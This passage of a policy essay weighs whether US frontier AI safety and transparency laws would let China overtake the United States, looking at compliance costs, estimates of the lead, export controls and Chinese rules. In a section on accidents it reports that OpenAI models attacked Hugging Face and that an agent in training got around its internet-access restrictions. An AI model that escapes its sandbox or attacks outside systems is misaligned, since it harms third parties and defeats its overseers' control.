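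The charge is stronger for a company that has just crossed the threshold. If monitoring every training run cost $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales but less than 0.1% for one with $65 billion. The difference might be smaller because the cost would depend on how many models a company trains, but part of the cost is fixed. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are a sensible response because they reserve the most expensive duty, the licensed verifier, for the largest developers. If California adopts OpenAI's proposal, it could limit the monitoring duty in the same way, but a small developer's model can also break into another company's systems.

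The companies' lobbying is mixed evidence on whether transparency laws are mainly a way to keep out competitors. If they were, OpenAI and Meta should have welcomed SB 53, but they lobbied against it. However, once a company has paid to comply with a law, it has a reason to want other companies to bear the same cost, and OpenAI began supporting SB 53 only after it was signed. Anthropic's earlier support is harder to explain this way, although the law would cost it relatively little because it already had a safety framework.

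A federal ceiling could benefit large developers more than any duty in SB 53. If Congress required only the disclosures these developers already make and barred states from requiring more, the developers would be protected from stricter state laws at almost no extra cost. Smaller companies would also benefit because they would not face those laws as they grew.

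## Whether regulation would cost the United States a race with China

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would let China overtake the United States. They have used this argument against both state disclosure laws and proposals to let officials block new models, although these measures would slow developers by very different amounts.

### The case against slowing down

In March 2025, while the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan, OpenAI argued to the White House that state AI laws benefit China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", citing R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. It asked Washington to shield companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership from state rules on frontier model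 security. Its example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and now co-chair of his council of science and technology advisers, warned against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in some coding tests. Sacks responded that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down", as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

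Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* that the winner of the race "will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily". In a September 2025 statement, Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he said a Chinese victory could produce a world order built on surveillance and coercion.

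The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws opens by linking AI leadership to American security and "dominance across many domains" (White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

Together, these statements make a serious argument with five premises:

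1. Leadership in AI matters greatly to a country's security and prosperity.
2. Regulation materially slows American developers.
3. Chinese developers will not face a comparable delay.
4. The lost time is enough to change which country leads.
5. Losing the lead would do more harm than the regulation prevents.

The argument that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China fails if any of its premises is false. A premise can also be true of a 90-day suspension but not of a duty to publish a report.

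### How much leadership matters

The military case for the first premise is strong. Sacks himself described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon". A country that has such a model first can fix its own software before others can use the same ability to attack it, or attack others before they fix theirs.

A lead would matter even more if AI systems did much of the work of designing their successors. The country with the better systems would then improve them faster, and a lead of a few months could grow to a few years. Otherwise, the follower would reach the same ability a few months later. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not turn that monopoly into lasting control. But this comparison may be too reassuring, because nuclear weapons could not help design better ones.

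Having the most capable model is also only one way to lead in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model in five of seven tests, and that the American coding company Cursor had built its own model on a Chinese one. The United States could therefore have the most capable models while much of the world builds on Chinese ones. Looser safety laws would do little to change that, because people choose Chinese models mainly for their price and the freedom to modify them.

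### What regulation costs American developers

Claims about compliance costs are much easier to find than estimates of them. A start-up group called state rules "a complete barrier to entry for startups" in a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Sacks said that fifty sets of rules would be hard for small companies, according to Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* says that a start-up has to take engineers away from its product to comply with a new state law.

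Broad AI laws could well cause the United States to lose a race with China, but the frontier laws exempt start-ups from most duties. At the large companies they cover, a ten-person compliance team might cost $4 million a year. Even ten times that would barely affect the training budget of a company with tens of billions of dollars in sales.

Time could be a bigger problem than money. The specialists who write risk assessments are often the people who test the models, so a release may have to wait for them. But only a large slowdown would threaten the American lead. If disclosure duties slowed all American development by 1%, the country would lose about 3.7 days a year, and a four-month lead would last 33 years. With a 20% slowdown, it would last 20 months. Since the leading developers already published frameworks and system cards before SB 53, their slowdown is probably much closer to 1%.

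Cruz cites Europe as evidence that regulation can cause a region to lose its technology industry. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he says the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that America's is now more than 50% larger. He attributes the gap to technology and shale gas, and blames Europe's "prior approval" approach to the internet for its lack of large technology companies. But the European Union's main internet law of 2000 barred member states from requiring prior authorisation for online services. Europe also has less venture capital and a market divided by language, so it is hard to tell from the comparison how much harm any one kind of rule does.

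Model rankings from 2026 give more direct evidence that SB 53 did not stop American developers from overtaking a strong Chinese competitor within two months. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one intelligence index in July, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). SB 53 had by then been in force for more than eight months. American developers might have moved faster without it.

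In July, Sacks cited bans on new data centres and pressure to require agency approval before models are released as examples of harmful policy. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois impose neither a ban nor an approval requirement. His argument is therefore mainly about controls on AI development, which could cause much longer delays than transparency rules.

The Trump administration tested whether regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China in June, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model while the two were off the market, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described the excitement it caused in Silicon Valley. Customers regained access after 19 days, and Anthropic must have lost sales in that time. The United States still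 had the lead the following month, when Kimi K3 entered the index in third place behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What China requires of its own developers

China regulates AI heavily, though mostly for different purposes. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file details with the national internet regulator if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Its rules require content to reflect "core socialist values", so companies must test whether their models give politically forbidden answers.

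In practice, the filing works much like an approval. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, 168 days later, after regulators had cleared it. Most of that wait came before the new rules took effect.

Since September 2025, Chinese services have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules on services that imitate human personalities took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported beforehand that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some custom agents.

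A Chinese developer faces a stricter check before a public launch than any American state imposes, so Cruz and Sacks are wrong if they mean that Chinese companies can launch whatever they like. But the filing rules cover services for the public in China, so they do not apply to a model that a company only trains and uses internally. They also do not require a published plan for preventing catastrophe. Chinese law therefore seems to put less pressure on the research that most worries supporters of the FRONTIER Act.

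OpenAI's point about enforcement also has some merit, because the American laws barely reach Chinese developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 training operations for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the largest Chinese models of 2025, which is less than a sixth of the legal threshold. Epoch's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is about 4 × 10^24. Newer Chinese models may have crossed the threshold, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

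### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead range from almost nothing to more than a year, partly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to around December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps of between four and 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. The Decoder noted that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while an independent index showed it holding fairly steady.

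In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched a model released only about four months before it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) then reported that Kimi K3 had upset the assumption that China was six to 12 months behind. By late November, however, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months and linked it to export controls and American efforts to stop Chinese companies from learning from American models' answers.

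| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the American models it matched | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months |

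The four-month average from Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which run only on their developers' servers. It can be mistaken for an estimate of China's position because many of the best open models are Chinese, but it leaves out closed Chinese models and would include an American open model if that were the best available.

Even people using the same test scores can disagree about how far Chinese models are behind American ones. Suppose American models score 148 in January and 152 in March, and a Chinese model scores 150 in July. The Chinese model is six months behind if it is compared with the January model, which it has beaten, but four months behind if it is compared with the March model, the first to exceed its score. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 150 in about February, which gives a gap of about five months.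 The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers fitted lines because developers release models at irregular intervals, which makes gaps between individual releases misleading.

A gap in scores can also look very different from a gap in time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. If both countries' models score close to the maximum on an easy test, a small difference in scores could correspond to a large difference in ability.

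Kimi K3's results show how much the answer depends on the task. It led a test of front-end coding, which is mostly building the visible parts of websites. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then tested it on 41 real vulnerabilities in browser software. It never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. These results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests, but cyber ability matters more to the security argument than website design.

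All these comparisons also use models that outsiders can test. OpenAI was running a more capable unreleased model in July, so the American lead may have been longer than the comparisons suggest. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

### How much of a four-month lead a law could use up

A four-month lead, or about 122 days, is at the short end of these estimates, so using it makes any delay look relatively large. The table compares it with an eight-month lead of 243 days. Under the table's assumptions, Chinese developers keep progressing at their usual speed and each day of delay shortens the lead by a day.

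| Measure | Delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report that needs three extra days | 3 days | 2% | 1% |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 | 19 days | 16% | 8% |
| Provisional emergency order | 45 days | 37% | 19% |
| Final emergency order | 90 days | 74% | 37% |
| Provisional order followed by a final one | 135 days | 111% | 56% |
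| Failed review and successful second review under S. 5616 | 190 days | 156% | 78% |

The figure of three days for the report is a guess, and a developer that writes the report during testing might lose no time. Frameworks and incident reports would normally not delay a release either. So the fourth premise looks false for disclosure at any plausible size of the lead.

The emergency orders cause much longer delays in the table, but the table overstates their effect on the country because an order stops one developer's model and leaves its American competitors free to continue. Suppose the leading company receives a 90-day order, and another American company is 30 days behind it. The second company reaches the same level of ability a month later, so the country loses 30 days, or about a quarter of its four-month lead. The loss could approach the full 90 days only if no American competitor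 was close, or if officials suspended several companies at once because their models had the same flaw.

An order that keeps a model off the market might also slow Chinese competitors, because nobody outside the company could distil the model during that time. On 8 September, the FBI and two other agencies said Chinese developers had used distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models, the Korea Times reported.

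Sacks's argument is stronger against a rule requiring approval before every release, because it would delay all American developers. But the delays would not add up from one model to the next. If each new model waited 90 days for approval while the company trained its successor, the tenth model would be 90 days late, not 900. The delay could grow with each model if developers needed income or feedback from one release to build the next. It would also grow if the rule restricted internal use, which S. 5616 did not.

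Anthropic would face such delays itself, yet in June 2026 it proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, according to Axios. Sacks dismissed this kind of proposal as regulatory capture. A rich company could survive a long review more easily than a new company could, but Anthropic would also have more sales to lose.

### Chips, power and export controls

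Regulation is only one influence on the US lead over China, and probably a small one compared with computing power. OpenAI (2025) told the White House in an October submission that maintaining the lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy. It described the state-by-state processes for energy projects as one of the biggest barriers to building what AI needs. Those processes are a form of regulation, but easing them would not require changing any safety law.

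China has the advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, ten times the American total of 54, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Much of the Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which produce less energy per gigawatt than gas or nuclear plants, but the gap is still very large. SAN also cites a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. A government worried about losing a few months could do a great deal about visas and power lines before it turned to relaxing transparency requirements.

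The United States leads China in chips, but recent policy has put some of that lead at risk. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

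If Tencent's 150,000 chips were all H200s and ran at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 20 days. That is more than six times Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used for Qwen3-Max. A shipment of this size could help a Chinese developer far more than any delay SB 53 causes its American competitors.

People who make the China argument disagree about strict controls on chip exports. OpenAI supported them in its March 2025 submission, which proposed changing a Biden-era export rule but keeping its basic structure. The Trump administration withdrew that rule two months later. Sacks calls himself a "China hawk" but defended the administration's approach against people who wanted a harder line, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). In *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, Lee (2025) accused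 the White House of using China as a "bogeyman" until technology companies wanted to sell there.

Supporters of chip sales reply that if Chinese developers depend on American chips, they are less likely to pay for the development of Chinese ones, and the United States keeps some leverage. This might be right over ten years, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counts, because the chips would help Chinese developers immediately.

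Congress may now tighten the rules through the annual defence bill for 2027. Republicans tried to attach preemption to a similar bill in 2025. As of 1 December, lawmakers were circulating language from four chip bills, according to Lau and colleagues. The latest version of one of these, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would stop Chinese customers from ever buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both want the defence bill to limit chip sales. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

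Johnson's position is at least consistent, since House Republican leaders also want federal law to replace state AI rules (Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Someone who wants to replace state rules and limit chip exports could reasonably say that the United States should slow its competitor and avoid slowing itself. Someone who opposes both export limits and state reporting rules would need to explain why reporting to California threatens the American lead more than supplying American chips to data centres in China.

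### Accidents and theft also cost time

A safety failure can delay a developer more than a safety law does. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

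No law required any of these pauses. Two weeks is 11% of a four-month lead and several times the three-day allowance for a report. Complying with a corrective order to repair the test environment in May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity, might have taken less time than the repairs and pauses that followed the attack.

The pauses partly support opponents of regulation, because the companies stopped voluntarily when they saw a problem, and they deserve some credit for that. But they stopped after outsiders had been harmed, and each company decided for itself when to start again. The pauses also suggest that developers don't believe every lost week is decisive, since two of the leading American companies accepted delays that neither California nor the federal government had ordered.

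The United States could lose its lead even faster through theft. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights on the day the model is released, the advantage from that model disappears at once, however quickly the company built it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and the FRONTIER Act would require them to report any unauthorised access. These requirements should help preserve the lead if they encourage better security.

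Transparency laws also create a security risk. A state office that collects incident reports and summaries of internal models would be an attractive target for foreign spies, and it may have weaker security than the developers. California exempts these documents from public-records requests, but the exemption does not protect them from hackers. This is a good reason to limit technical details in routine reports and to fund proper security for the offices that hold them.

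### Whether the safety gained is worth the lost time

Chinese open-weight models limit what American controls can achieve. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended an American model because it could help novices attack power grids, a Chinese company could still publish a model with the same ability six months later. Anyone could then download it, and no American official could withdraw it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks despite its safeguards, and that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards.

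The order would still give utilities time. Six months may be enough for them to repair the weaknesses that the American model found, especially if they can use that model under supervision. But the benefit is temporary, so anyone who supports long suspensions needs to say what people will do with the time.

As a rough comparison, suppose losing the lead would be as bad as the catastrophe an order aims to prevent. An order that raises the chance of losing the lead by one percentage point is then worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than one point. If losing the lead would be only a tenth as bad, a cut of more than a tenth of a point is enough. Nobody knows these figures, but a disclosure duty adds almost nothing to the chance of losing the lead, so even a small safety benefit can justify it.

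Andreessen Horowitz's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* lists innovation versus safety among the "false choices" in Washington's debates. The firm and Trahan agree on this point, though they favor different rules.

### Racing and agreement

Each country may also make the other less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that compete to build a powerful AI first and can move faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger increases with the number of teams and their hostility to one another. It can also increase when the teams know more about everyone's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to take risks.

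That result is an objection to some disclosure. Sacks reacted to Kimi K3 much as the model predicts, treating evidence of a close competitor as a reason for fewer controls. But Kimi's abilities became public when Moonshot released it, not through a transparency law. The frontier laws mostly add information about risks and safeguards, and California keeps its summaries of internal models confidential. A company might also find it easier to take precautions if it knows that a competitor is taking them.

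The two governments have started to discuss the problem. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Reuters reported. Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Chinese officials have their own reasons to take part, since they have warned that AI threatens security and governance. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, replied in *An open letter to David Sacks* that overregulation did not explain China's progress, and that the United States should consider working with China instead of starting a new cold war.

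A sceptic would answer that China could promise restraint while continuing in secret. Verification would be hard. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but those images don't show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or recommending videos. But large training runs need many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so a limit on the largest runs might be easier to check than a limit on what models can do.

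Any such agreement would also require domestic legal powers. An incident channel works only if the US government learns of incidents, and in July that depended on OpenAI and Hugging Face choosing to disclose what had happened. If Trump and Xi agreed that each country would suspend models that escape their test environments, Trump could ask OpenAI to comply, but no American frontier AI law would let him require it.
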